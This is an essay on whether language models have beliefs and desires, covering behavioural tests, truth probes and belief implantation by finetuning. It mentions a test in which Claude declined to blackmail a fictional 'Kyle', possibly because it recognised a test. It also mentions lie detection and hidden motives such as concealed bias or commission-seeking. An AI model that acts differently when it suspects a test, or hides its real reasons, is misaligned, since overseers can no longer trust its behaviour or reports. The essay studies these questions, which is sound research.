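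None of the 16 requests is about the model itself. "The probability is 0.2" is a claim about a patient. The study therefore uses the kind of evidence that Davidson and Ramsey allowed.

If the model acts on a degree of belief, a single number *z* between 0 and 1 should account for all 16 answers to a case. Nobody observes *z*, so it has to be inferred with the statistical model. Without restrictions on *z*, finding such a number would prove nothing, because a long enough decimal could encode any set of answers. Smolin and Wilder therefore required that a higher *z* always make a "yes" decision more likely. They also required that, once *z* is known, one answer give no further information about another.

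The researchers tested nine models. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, was among the weakest, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra was the strongest. The others were two larger versions of Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. For each model and each kind of problem, the researchers fitted the statistical model on four-fifths of the cases and tested it on the rest. For each test case, they inferred *z* from the three likelihood answers alone and used it to predict the thirteen decisions. They then did the reverse, inferring *z* from the decisions alone and predicting the likelihood answers.

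One of their scores is the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. For highly capable models, this score was between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models, and in general, the more capable a model was, the better one hidden number predicted its answers. Adding a second hidden number to the statistical model, or allowing a more flexible relation between *z* and the answers, did not detectably improve the predictions.

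### Predicting decisions of a new kind

In those tests the statistical model had already seen how the language model responded to each wording. For a harder test, Smolin and Wilder made it predict responses to a wording it had never seen. They used one formula for all the decisions with stated stakes:

logit Pr(act) = α + β[logit(*z*) − logit(τ)]

Here τ is the threshold that the request implies, and logit(*p*) is the logarithm of the odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The number α measures a general readiness or reluctance to act, and β measures how sharply the decision changes as the belief crosses the threshold.

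Suppose α = 0, β = 4 and the threshold is one in three, which is odds of 1 to 2. If *z* is 0.5, the odds are even, which is twice the threshold's odds. The formula raises this ratio to the power β, so the odds of acting are 2⁴ = 16 to 1, a probability of about 0.94. If *z* is 0.2, the odds are 1 to 4, half the threshold's, so the odds of acting are 1 to 16, a probability of about 0.06.

| Degree of belief *z* | Threshold τ | Probability of acting if β = 4 | Probability of acting if β = 1 |
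|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1/3 | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| 0.2 | 1/3 | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | over 0.99 | 0.83 |

In the last two rows, the same degree of belief leads to opposite decisions because the stakes differ, so *z* is more than a record of how often the model says yes. Similarly, a doctor may act on the possibility of a disease she thinks unlikely because it is too dangerous to miss. With β at 1, the belief influences the decision in the right direction but does not determine it.

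The researchers fitted the formula on two of the three wordings and predicted decisions under the third. They did the same with the three kinds of problem, and then tested it on a new wording and a new kind of problem together. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked cases almost perfectly and accounted for roughly 60% to 80% of the variation. For weaker models, the predictions were much less accurate than when the formula had been fitted on examples of the same kind. An observer can therefore learn rather little about how a weak model will act on one kind of problem, such as treating patients, from its decisions on another, such as betting about werewolves.

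### How good a stated probability is

Most researchers who want a model's degree of belief ask for a probability. Smolin and Wilder compared predictions based on that number with predictions based on all the model's other answers to the case. For the best models, the single number gave over 90% of the predictive performance above chance, so it carried most of the information needed to predict the models' other answers. For weak models it was a considerably poorer summary. The result doesn't show that a model that says 0.2 has a belief of exactly that strength, because the units of *z* come from the stated probability by construction.

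Those answers may still not fit the stated number in the way the instructions require. Weaker models often needed a higher *z* to accept a bet than to follow an equivalent threshold, though such differences largely disappeared in the strongest model. Smolin and Wilder leave open whether this is irrational, since a cautious person might also avoid bets. They conclude that it can be useful to treat even weaker models as having degrees of belief, though perhaps not in the form of probabilities.

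The written reasoning may explain some of this consistency. Every request included an instruction to reason before answering, so a capable model could write down an estimate, compare it with the threshold and choose accordingly. Careful people do the same, and it doesn't make the prediction less accurate. But the decision may follow from an assertion the model has just written, and the test can't show what the model would do without writing first.

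Reasoning also changes the estimate itself. In another experiment with Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, the researchers sampled five separate passages of reasoning about each case and asked for a probability five times after each one. Around half of the variation between answers to the same case depended on which passage came before the answer. An attribution can therefore be correct in one conversation and wrong in another with the same model, so it is unclear which entity has the belief.

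### When models say one thing and do another

Other recent studies have found models whose decisions don't match their stated beliefs. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) asked models questions whose answers they had no way of knowing, and varied the amount of fabricated evidence from none to a full, authoritative-looking panel. The full panel made models commit to an answer 48 percentage points more often, but moved their stated probabilities only about 3 points further from 50%.

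Stated confidence still helped distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones. On a mix of both, six open-weight models chose correctly between acting and declining 67.9% of the time. A simple cut-off on their stated confidence would have chosen correctly 83.7% of the time.

An interpretationist might say that the panel made the model more willing to commit itself without changing its belief. In Smolin and Wilder's formula, α would rise while *z* stayed the same. On that reading the model isn't behaving rationally, because evidence should make an agent readier to bet only by changing what it thinks likely. The interpretationist must either assume less rationality or say that the model's actions reveal a belief that differs from its stated number.

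Yamin and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, devised a test for the second possibility. Suppose a model gives every patient a 50% chance of disease, yet screens mostly those who turn out to be ill. Its choices then contain information about the patients that its stated probabilities don't, so the agent must, in the paper's words, "know more than they say". The test involves training one predictor of the truth on the stated probabilities and another on the probabilities and actions together. If the second predictor does better, the stated probability can't be the whole belief behind the action. Smolin and Wilder applied a related test to *z* and found that the decisions of highly capable models contained little information beyond it.

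*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct example of a model's reports conflicting with its actions. The researchers had gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small open model from OpenAI, navigate a maze drawn in text, where it had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. In three cases they describe, the model correctly reported a wall in one direction and still chose to move that way.

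Three cases don't establish how often this happens, but the researchers also followed decisions as they formed. They interrupted the model's reasoning at many points, made it choose a move, and separately asked it six questions about the maze. The chosen move changed between one point and the next 682 times. Only 14 of those changes coincided with any answer switching from right to wrong or from wrong to right. When the model abandoned a good move for a bad one, all six answers stayed correct in 66 of 161 cases.

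The reports were still useful, because adding them to a forecast based on behaviour made it better at predicting when the model was about to drop a good move. The model also answered the questions in separate runs, so its answers may not reflect what it was relying on when it chose its moves.

Okcu and colleagues also tried to infer what the model wanted from its moves, as an interpreter would. The inferred preferences predicted 45.2% of its moves in unfamiliar situations when the model had reasoned first, and 29.2% when it had not. Guessing randomly among the four directions would be right 25% of the time. Neither result seems good enough to count as predicting "sufficiently well", though their method looked only one step ahead and a better one might predict more.

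These findings don't contradict those of Smolin and Wilder, who asked for single decisions on paper and acknowledge that longer tasks remain to be tested. A model could give 16 consistent answers about a patient and still walk into a wall during a longer task. But an interpretationist who accepts both sets of results has to restrict the attribution to the situations in which it predicts the model's behaviour, and a kidney questionnaire covers only a narrow range of situations.

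### Too many believers

A thermostat seems to pass the interpretationist's test easily, because we can predict when it will switch on the heating by attributing to it a belief and a desire about the temperature. Smolin and Wilder's statistical test has the same weakness. An ordinary medical risk calculator, connected to a rule that outputs "screen" above the required threshold, would be perfectly consistent across every wording, but few people would say that it believes anything about the patient.

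*AI Wellbeing* (2025) distinguishes two responses. Pure interpretationism accepts that anything we can interpret as having certain beliefs has them. Supplemented interpretationism adds a condition. Dennett's condition is that attributing beliefs to the system must explain it *better* than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does. Someone who knows the thermostat's set temperature can already predict everything it will do, so attributing beliefs to it adds nothing. The same is true of the risk calculator, whose formula anyone can look up. By contrast, nobody can yet predict a large language model's answers by reading its weights.

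An obvious objection is that this view makes belief depend on ignorance, so that a model would stop believing things if engineers learned to predict its answers from its weights. Dennett considered a similar case about people. He imagined Martians who could use physics to predict every human movement from the positions of particles, and argued that they would still miss something. When someone agrees over the phone to bring home a bottle of wine, we can predict without physics that she will arrive with one. Countless different movements of particles would fulfil that prediction, and the Martians could not explain why such a simple forecast works.

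Dennett also pointed out that little about the thermostat ties its supposed belief to rooms. If someone moves the device to a boiler, the same states will count as beliefs about a boiler. The more ways a system can detect and respond to things, the fewer descriptions of its beliefs fit. By this standard, consistent answers about patients, werewolves and survey experiments are better evidence of what a system believes than a thousand decisions about one threshold.

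Lederman and Mahowald are less troubled by simple believers, stressing that interpretationism allows very simple creatures to have attitudes and doesn't presuppose consciousness, sentience or intelligence. This somewhat weakens the objection, since a believing thermostat sounds absurd partly because the idea suggests that it has an inner life.

### Several attributions that fit equally well

Quine thought his linguist could never settle on a single correct translation from behaviour alone. Whenever a rabbit is present, so are undetached parts of a rabbit and a brief stage in a rabbit's life. The linguist could make any of these translations fit everything the locals say by adjusting how other words are translated. Inferring beliefs and desires raises a more practical problem, because different combinations of them can explain the same action. A doctor who doesn't screen a patient may think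 the disease unlikely, or may think it fairly likely but dislike screening.

The formula above gives the trade-off exactly. Suppose again that β is 4, and compare two descriptions of the same model. In the first, *z* is 0.2 and α is 0, so the model thinks the disease is unlikely and follows its instructions. In the second, *z* is one third and α is about −2.8, so it thinks the disease is more likely but is reluctant to act. For a threshold of one in three, both give a probability of about 0.06. They also agree at every other threshold, because the higher belief and the greater reluctance cancel exactly. We can shift the beliefs about all 500 patients in this way, so no number of decisions with stated stakes will show which description is right.

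Smolin and Wilder avoid the problem by using the model's stated probability to set the scale. If that probability averages 0.2 for patients of this sort, they accept the first description. This is reasonable, but it assumes that the model's assertions express its beliefs. Like Davidson, the interpreter of a language model therefore needs to know that the speaker holds his sentences true.

Role-play puts that assumption in doubt. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing*, observes that people answer questions because they want something and believe that answering will help. If a model also answers for reasons, an interpreter has to identify them. A wish to inform the user would explain many answers, but so would a wish to sound like a knowledgeable doctor. Dung and Thormann (2026) catalogue accounts that treat deceptive behaviour in language models as role-play, and complain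 that researchers use the vocabulary of role-play in different and possibly contradictory ways.

The same ambiguity affects Claude's decision not to blackmail Kyle. Claude may have believed the scenario was a test and wanted to do well, or it may have believed Kyle was real and wanted to avoid harming him. It may also have played the role of a well-behaved assistant without forming any view of its situation. We can't tell which explanation is right from that decision alone.

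Interpretationists reply that when rival attributions predict different behaviour in some further situation, the interpreter should test that situation. If Claude held back only because it recognised a test, it should behave worse as the scenario becomes more convincing. If it held back out of concern for a Kyle it took to be real, no such change is expected. A role-player should act differently once someone gives it a good enough reason to leave the role. When the rival attributions predict the same behaviour in every possible situation, interpretationists say there is nothing further to be right or wrong about, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit thermometers can show different numbers for the same temperature. This works well for a change of units but is harder to accept for the reluctant doctor, since most of us think he either does or doesn't consider the disease likely, however he behaves.

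### Right behaviour, wrong insides

In 1981 Ned Block described a machine that behaves perfectly but, he argued, has no intelligence. Its programmers have written down every sensible conversation of a certain length. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins that way and prints the next line. It would seem to have views on politics and the weather, and an interpreter who treated it as a rational believer would predict its behaviour well. But it only looks up answers, and the programmers did whatever thinking went into them.

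Current language models don't work like this. Millière and Buckner note that the models memorise some passages word for word but also produce text that appears nowhere in their training data, and that their capacity for memorising is limited. Nobody could build Block's machine in any case. If each step had only ten sensible continuations, a conversation of a hundred steps would require 10<sup>100</sup> entries, and the observable universe contains about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. Anything that talks sensibly at length must therefore use a method that needs less storage than looking up whole conversations.

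That is a good defence of behaviour as evidence. It doesn't help interpretationism as an account of what makes an attribution true, because Block's objection to that account requires only that his machine be conceivable. The interpretationist can insist that the machine would have beliefs, which many people find incredible. Or she can add a condition about how the behaviour is produced, but then behaviour alone no longer determines whether a system has beliefs. Lewis never claimed that it did, since the facts he started from included Karl's inner workings.

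Most philosophers of mind probably hold some form of representationalism, according to a 2011 estimate by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel quoted in *AI Wellbeing*. They would want to know whether anything inside the model carries the content that *z* summarises. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein therefore examine internal representations as well as dispositions to act, and they find the evidence about dispositions inconclusive.

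Smolin and Wilder concede that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that these are evidence of belief. Such a sceptic might use Chalmers's term instead. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he describes the models as having "quasi-beliefs", which a system has if we can interpret its behaviour as that of a believer. The predictions would be just as accurate under that name, and just as useful to anyone deciding whether to trust the model with a patient.

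A sceptic who looks inside the model will still need the behavioural work. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues that attributing attitudes to AI systems should start from what the systems do, and Smolin and Wilder make a similar case for their own method. Someone searching a network's activations for a belief about kidney disease has to know how that belief would affect the model's behaviour. In Smolin and Wilder's test, it would make the model state a higher probability, accept more of the bets and recommend screening at thresholds where it otherwise would not.

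## When does something inside a model count as a belief?

Smolin and Wilder inferred their hidden number from a model's answers alone. A representationalist won't call that number a belief until someone finds an internal state behind it.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives practical reasons for looking inside a model that don't depend on this theory. Bets like Ramsey's reveal what a person believes only if she cares about the stakes, and a model can't spend its winnings and may not want them. But researchers can read every number a network computes, change any of them and start again from the same state, which nobody can do with a brain. Observers now have more behaviour to study than they did in 2024, because models use tools and carry out long tasks. Even so, a model that interviews job applicants could base a recommendation on race and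 give acceptable reasons instead, and someone who read only those reasons would not know.

### Information and use

An internal state can't be a belief unless it is about something. Philosophers have many theories of what gives mental states their content, and Chalmers finds two principles in most of them.

According to the information principle, a state represents what it correlates with under the right conditions, such as those in which the system evolved or was trained. Some neurons in the visual system fire when an edge at a particular angle is in view, so they represent edges at that angle. According to the use principle, what a state represents depends on what it causes. If amplifying some activity in a network makes it produce text about cats, this is evidence that the activity represents cats.

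What an internal state correlates with explains perception fairly well, but it is hard to say what a thought about addition or democracy would have to correlate with. How the state is used explains abstract concepts better but often leaves several interpretations open, so philosophers increasingly appeal to both.

Chalmers discusses an experiment that relied almost entirely on use. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues looked for the part of a language model that makes it complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They found that one of the middle layers mattered most, and altered it so that the model wrote "Rome". The altered model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, as if it had a new belief. But when a prompt began "Rome has a tower called", the model did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower". A person who believed that the tower was in Rome would make the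 connection in both directions.

### A board the model never saw

An early experiment on the game Othello combined probes, which test whether a model contains some information, with interventions, which test whether the model uses it. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Goldstein and Levinstein recount how Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model in 2023 on lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3". The lists did not include the rules or any picture of the board, yet the model learned to propose mostly legal moves.

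The researchers then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time, but that alone doesn't show that the model kept track of the board. A probe might have extracted the list of moves from the activations and computed the position itself, using rules it learned during its own training.

To rule this out, the researchers edited the activations so that a square that had read as black now read as white. The model then proposed moves that suited the altered board. It did this even for positions that no legal sequence of moves can produce, so it could not have been recalling similar games from its training data.

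Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that a simpler kind of probe could read the board if they labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. These labels matched the model's representation of the board better than the original labels of black and white. Other researchers found that part of the model's skill comes from rules of thumb, which it uses alongside its record of the board. The edits still show that the record influences the model's moves, but not that everything the model does depends on it.

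Chalmers is willing to say that such a model has an attitude, in his undemanding sense, towards the proposition that there is a black disc on e4. Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious about generalizing beyond the game. They point out that the rules of Othello, much like a grammar, allow some sequences of moves and not others, so tracking a board may be rather different from understanding physical causes.

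### Four criteria

Each Othello probe reads one square. Nobody could train a separate probe for every fact that a chatbot might have a view on, so Herrmann and Levinstein look for a more general internal representation, one that distinguishes the sentences a model takes to be true from those it takes to be false and that the model uses when generating text. They propose four criteria for calling such a representation belief-like.

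| Criterion | What it requires | Example of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Readings are mostly right on matters the model should know about | Compare readings with settled facts, such as which country a city is in |
| Coherence | Readings respect logic and don't depend on wording | Swap the halves of "Paris is in France and Proust was French" and check that the reading stays the same |
| Uniformity | The same method of reading works for different subjects | Train a probe on sentences about cities and try it on sentences about plants |
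| Use | The model relies on the representation as it would on a belief | Change the representation and see whether the model's answers change to match |

The accuracy requirement allows for false beliefs. Researchers first have to find the internal representation of what the model takes to be true, and the best place to look is among things the model almost certainly gets right. This reasoning resembles Davidson's principle of charity. Once researchers can read the representation, they can use it to discover false beliefs too. Accuracy also matters because true beliefs are supposed to explain why models answer so many questions correctly, and a representation that was usually wrong couldn't explain that.

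Researchers can test accuracy only on facts that nobody disputes. The true statements about such facts are also the ones that are easy to verify online and that most Westerners believe, so a probe may have learned to detect one of those properties instead of truth.

Coherence can be tested without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way contains an odd or an even number of stars, but a model's credences in the two possibilities should add up to one. But coherence is not enough to identify a model's beliefs, because the sentences that are true in a consistent novel are also coherent, and a representation of what most Westerners believe might be too.

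Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate use with a model that is asked whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple on a walk in the rain, and normally recommends the umbrella. Researchers could shift its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward falsehood. If the model then recommends the newspaper, it was relying on that activation. It is harder to say in general how a change of belief should affect a model's behavior, because that depends on what the model is trying to achieve. For example, knowing more truths would help a model give better advice if it aims to be honest, but would also help it lie more convincingly if it aims to deceive.

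They think a representation can meet each criterion to different degrees, and the better it does, the more helpful it is to think of it as belief-like. People aren't perfectly coherent either. If nothing in a model came close to meeting the criteria, they think saying the model has beliefs would probably not be useful.

A stricter representationalist might object that requiring a uniform representation of truth confuses having a belief with having one that is easy to find. If a model stored truth in a different form for every subject, its answers could still depend on what it took to be true. Herrmann and Levinstein concede that such a model would have beliefs in some sense, but not a single representation of truth that anyone could read. They call uniformity a pragmatic requirement and expect that what counts as uniform will change as methods improve. Uniformity is therefore better understood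 as a condition for measuring beliefs than as part of what a belief is.

### Truth probes and the word "not"

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to tell true sentences from false ones using a model's activations, and the probes achieved high accuracy. Levinstein and Herrmann noticed that the sentences included "Paris is the capital of France" but no negations such as "Paris is not the capital of France". When they added negated sentences to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes failed this simple test of coherence because what they had learned to detect correlated with truth only in affirmative sentences.

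Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then showed that training a probe on both affirmative and negated sentences largely solved the problem. A probe trained this way on one topic also worked on other topics. It remained unclear why a probe trained only on affirmative sentences failed.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, offered an explanation. They gave models one statement at a time and recorded the activation at its last token, which in their main model was a list of 4,096 numbers. We can picture such a list as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. In this space, they found two directions that matter for truth. Along the general truth direction, *t*<sub>G</sub>, true statements lie on one side and false ones on the other, whether or not they contain "not". Along the polarity-sensitive direction, *t*<sub>P</sub>, affirmative statements separate in the same way, but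 negated statements separate the opposite way round. They summarised this in a formula:

activation ≈ μ + τ*t*<sub>G</sub> + τ*p* *t*<sub>P</sub>

Here μ is the average activation for the topic, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and *p* is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one.

A small example shows how a probe goes wrong. Suppose the two directions, *t*<sub>G</sub> and *t*<sub>P</sub>, are at right angles and have lengths 1 and 1.5. In affirmative sentences *p* is always +1, so true and false ones differ along the sum *t*<sub>G</sub> + *t*<sub>P</sub>, and a probe trained only on these sentences learns that sum. To score a new sentence, the probe subtracts the average and takes the dot product of the result with *t*<sub>G</sub> + *t*<sub>P</sub>. It labels the sentence "true" if the score is positive.

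For a true affirmative sentence, the remainder is *t*<sub>G</sub> + *t*<sub>P</sub>, so the score is 1² + 1.5² = 3.25. For a true negated sentence, the remainder is *t*<sub>G</sub> − *t*<sub>P</sub>, so the score is 1² − 1.5² = −1.25 and the probe classifies the sentence as false.

| Sentence | Score from a probe trained on affirmative sentences | Score along *t*<sub>G</sub> alone |
|---|---|---|
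| Paris is in France (true) | +3.25 | +1 |
| Paris is in Spain (false) | −3.25 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Spain (true) | −1.25 | +1 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | +1.25 | −1 |

If *t*<sub>P</sub> were shorter than *t*<sub>G</sub>, the probe would classify negated sentences correctly, though by a smaller margin. If they were equally long, every negated sentence would score zero and the probe would do no better than chance.

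In real activations, a randomly chosen true statement scored higher along the general direction than a randomly chosen false one about 98% of the time. The direction also worked for statements joined by "and" or "or" and for statements in German. Bürger and colleagues found similar pairs of directions in models from several companies. Their lie detector, trained only on simple facts, was 94% accurate at recognising lies that a model told in more realistic situations.

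This deals with the failure on negated sentences and is good evidence of coherence and uniformity. It is weaker evidence of use, which Marks and Tegmark tested more directly. They asked a model whether a statement was true, changed its activations from the pattern for truth to the pattern for falsehood or the reverse, and measured how likely the model then was to answer "True" or "False". But answering true-or-false questions is a narrow skill, and a belief that umbrellas keep people dry should also affect the model's advice about what to pack.

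### Implanting a false belief

Researchers usually train truth probes with labels based on the facts, and capable models mostly get simple facts right. To tell whether a measurement tracks the model's beliefs or the facts, researchers need cases where the two differ. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to create such cases by making models believe 24 false claims. Some were plausible, such as a news event dated after the model's training data ended. Others contradicted basic science, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

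They compared three methods, mostly on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta:

- Prompting. Instructions at the start of the conversation present the claim as fact. The researchers had another model write 20 versions and kept the most convincing.
- Mechanistic editing. An algorithm called AlphaEdit changes selected weights so that a phrase about, say, the best temperature for baking a cake leads to a new answer.
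- Synthetic document finetuning. The researchers train the model further on 40,000 generated texts, such as articles and textbooks, that support the claim, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

Slocum and colleagues tested how deeply a model held false claims, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. Besides asking about the claim directly, they had the model write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. None of these tasks mentions the claim, but a model that believed it should take it into account. The researchers also challenged the claim by telling the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles, asking it to find the errors in a text that assumed the claim, and having another model argue against the claim over four turns.

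Mechanistic editing performed poorly throughout. Prompted models and models trained on documents both applied most of the claims in related tasks. Under pressure, prompted models often abandoned the claims, while models trained on documents generally kept them and sometimes tried to persuade their opponent. Letting a model reason at greater length made no consistent difference.

Models' acceptance of the least plausible claims was fragile even after training on documents. The model that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but correctly identified the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. If belief comes in degrees, we can say the model partly believed the law. We could also say it believed the law in one context and not in another.

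The internal measurements were less clear. An ordinary truth probe, trained on general knowledge, mostly classified the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false, both in models trained on documents and in prompted models. A probe can therefore classify a claim as true even when the model will abandon that claim if challenged.

In a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims into a smaller Llama model and included 20 facts it already knew. They trained probes on all but one of these 60 topics and tested them on the one left out, looking for any direction that separated the implanted falsehoods from the truths. The probes detected most of the falsehoods. For models trained on documents, they missed all the false claims about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. The model had the least contrary knowledge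 about these claims, so they were the easiest to implant.

A probe's ability to detect a claim doesn't show that the model disbelieves it. The probe may have picked up traces of words expressing surprise, which are more common in generated documents than in ordinary web pages.

Slocum and colleagues measure how closely an implanted claim resembles what a model learned in ordinary training. The comparison makes sense for someone who already accepts that the model believes what it learned that way, such as that Paris is in France. It gives a sceptic no new reason to accept this, since the two could match perfectly without either being a belief.

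### Belief or acceptance

The prompted models acted on a claim while the conversation required it and often dropped it when challenged. People also treat claims as given for some purpose, which the philosopher Michael Bratman called acceptance and distinguished from belief. A lawyer can accept in court that her client is innocent without believing it. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across contexts, while what someone accepts depends on what she is doing and what is at stake. In the blackmail test, Claude might have treated Kyle as real because the task required it, without believing that he was.

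Daniel Friedman and Eamon Duede argue in *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* that current probes are too coarse to tell belief from acceptance. The lawyer's assumption that her client is innocent guides what she says, covers every topic that comes up at the trial and has to fit with the rest of her case. If the client is innocent, the assumption is also accurate, so it could meet all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria whether or not she believes it. To find out whether she does, we would have to see what she says outside court, or change what depends on the assumption. Friedman and Duede think that models need to be tested in the same way, and that just designing a dataset that a probe could learn the difference from would be a research project in itself.

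They compare this to neuroscience, where critics have similarly complained about studying circuits without studying behaviour. Weakly electric fish sense objects in the dark with an electric field. Researchers had studied their responses by applying signals to the whole fish. The researchers realised only when they observed the fish hunting that such signals come mainly from other fish communicating, while prey affect a small part of the field. When they applied more local signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

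The experiments with implanted claims partly support Friedman and Duede. An ordinary truth probe gave similar results for prompted claims and claims learned from documents, and the difference between them showed only when the model was challenged in conversation.

But researchers can use a probe in more than one context. Suppose a model reads a patient's file and decides whether to screen him, and researchers gradually raise the penalty for missing a sick patient. If the model screens more often while the probe's reading for "this patient is ill" stays the same, the reading behaves as a belief should. If the reading rises with the penalty, the model may only be treating the patient as ill to avoid the penalty. Researchers could then keep the penalty fixed, add a test result to the file and check whether the reading responds to the evidence.

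Accepting this reply means accepting much of what Friedman and Duede want, since the probe becomes one instrument in a study of behaviour across contexts. The probe is still worth having, because a model's decision to screen may reflect both the probability it assigns to the disease and how bad a mistake would be, and a measurement taken before the decision might separate the two. Friedman and Duede don't propose abandoning internal methods, but they think these methods contribute less than their advocates suppose.

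### Can interpretability find a mental state?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a network's internal mechanisms produce its behaviour. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, deny that its methods alone can discover a model's mental states. They do think that ChatGPT has beliefs and desires, and that we can tell this from how it answers questions. In their view, finding a representation inside a model is neither necessary nor sufficient for attributing a mental state or a step of reasoning to it.

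To show that it isn't necessary, Cappelen and Dever consider the rules of grammar that linguists attribute to speakers. They imagine a speaker whose brain has a "Chomsky module" that contains those rules but takes no part in ordinary speech. She builds sentences with quick rules of thumb, and the module occasionally checks the results and corrects the rules of thumb. Cappelen and Dever think she is following the rules of grammar, although a scan of her brain while she is talking would find only the rules of thumb. The module needn't even be in her head, because a linguist who corrected her or a community that enforced the rules could do the same job. By the same reasoning, a model might be drawing a logical inference even if nobody can find the steps among its activations.

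The example works best for rules, where the standard naturally seems to lie outside the individual. It is less convincing for a judgement made at a particular moment. Whether Claude took the scenario about Kyle for a test in one conversation can hardly depend on how a community corrects Claude. If nothing in the network differed between that run and one in which Claude took Kyle to be real, it is hard to see what the judgement would consist in. Cappelen and Dever are right, though, that a failed search proves little, because researchers may have looked in the wrong layer or for the wrong pattern.

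To show that finding a mechanism isn't sufficient, Cappelen and Dever describe a network that recognises animals in photographs. Researchers isolate a neuron and compute which image excites it most. They see a dog's snout in the image and conclude that the network recognises dogs partly by their snouts. Cappelen and Dever object that the image is only a pattern of pixels and that the researchers supplied the description. They add that if a pattern of neurons in the shape of Argentina lit up whenever you thought about Aristotle, it wouldn't mean that you were thinking about Argentina.

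A representationalist can agree and point to the principles of information and use. The Argentina pattern doesn't represent Argentina, because it doesn't correlate with anything about the country or make you act on thoughts about it. The Othello researchers described an activation as a black disc because it varied with the state of the board and changing it changed the model's moves to match, not because it looked like one. Cappelen and Dever leave room for this reply, since they allow that interpretability results might support conclusions about content when combined with further philosophical argument. The two principles are such an argument, and someone who rejects them will not find the experiments persuasive.

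Someone who accepts both principles may still be unable to settle on one description. Friedman and Duede point out that "widely believed by experts" or "reasonable" might fit the training data for truth probes about as well as "true" does. Researchers can distinguish these descriptions using sentences that experts were wrong about, if they know which ones those are. They can't do this for open questions, such as whether string theory is correct, where it would be most interesting to know what a model thinks.

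### Breaking ties between attributions

Internal evidence can help when two explanations fit a model's behaviour equally well. In Smolin and Wilder's formula, a model that thinks a disease unlikely makes the same decisions as one that thinks it fairly likely but is reluctant to act. Suppose researchers found one internal state that influenced both the model's estimate of the risk and its decision about whether to screen, and another that influenced only the decision. They could then reasonably call the first a degree of belief and the second a reluctance, and ask how strong each was for a given patient.

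Researchers would still have to work out which reading corresponds to a probability of 0.2. They could take readings for dice and cards, where the correct probability is known, but this assumes that the model gets easy cases right. Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy criterion depends on the same assumption.

What a model's internal states are about may depend partly on things outside the model. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a distant planet where the lakes contain a clear liquid that looks exactly like water but isn't. A person there could be in the same internal state as someone on Earth but be thinking about a different substance. If that is right, examining activations alone could not determine what they are about. Chalmers suggests that interpreters also consider the surroundings, or describe the thought in terms that would fit both people, such as "the clear liquid around here".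 The second option is usually almost as useful for predicting what a model will do.

A more practical limit is that probes need labeled examples. Researchers can label "Bhopal is in India" as true by looking it up, but they have no comparable list of what a model wants. Chalmers doubts that probing extends to goals unless researchers have an independent way of knowing what the model's goals are.

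## What would show that a model wants or intends something?

A model's goals are harder to identify than its beliefs, because researchers can use facts to label data for a truth probe, but those facts don't show what the model wants. For example, checking whether users are satisfied doesn't show whether the model wants them to be.

Researchers could create labels for training a probe by assigning goals, for example by telling a model in half of its prompts to sell as many phones as possible. The probe would probably learn to separate the two halves, but it might only detect that a prompt contains an instruction about phones, which a model can represent without adopting. Researchers also can't calibrate the probe on easy cases, as they do with belief. An honest adviser and a skilled liar may know exactly the same facts, so a model's competence doesn't show which goals it has.

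### One recommendation, several possible goals

Observers mostly infer goals from actions, using the belief-desire-action principle. In the version that *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* takes from *AI Wellbeing*, an agent with a desire is disposed to act in ways that would satisfy it if the agent's beliefs were true. For example, someone who wants milk will open an empty fridge if she believes there is milk in it.

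An action alone doesn't show what a model believes or wants. Suppose a travel assistant recommends the Harbour Hotel over the Park Hotel. It may want to save the customer money and believe that the Harbour is cheaper. It may want to spare her a walk and believe that the Harbour is closer to her meeting. Or it may want to earn its operator a commission and believe that only the Harbour pays one. It might also have no relevant goal and recommend whichever hotel comes first on the list. Testers can separate these explanations by changing one factor at a time.

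| Change | Wants a low price | Wants a short walk | Wants a commission | Picks the first on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Harbour | Harbour | Harbour | Harbour |
| The Park becomes cheaper | Park | Harbour | Harbour | Harbour |
| The meeting moves next to the Park | Harbour | Park | Harbour | Harbour |
| Only the Park pays a commission | Harbour | Harbour | Park | Harbour |
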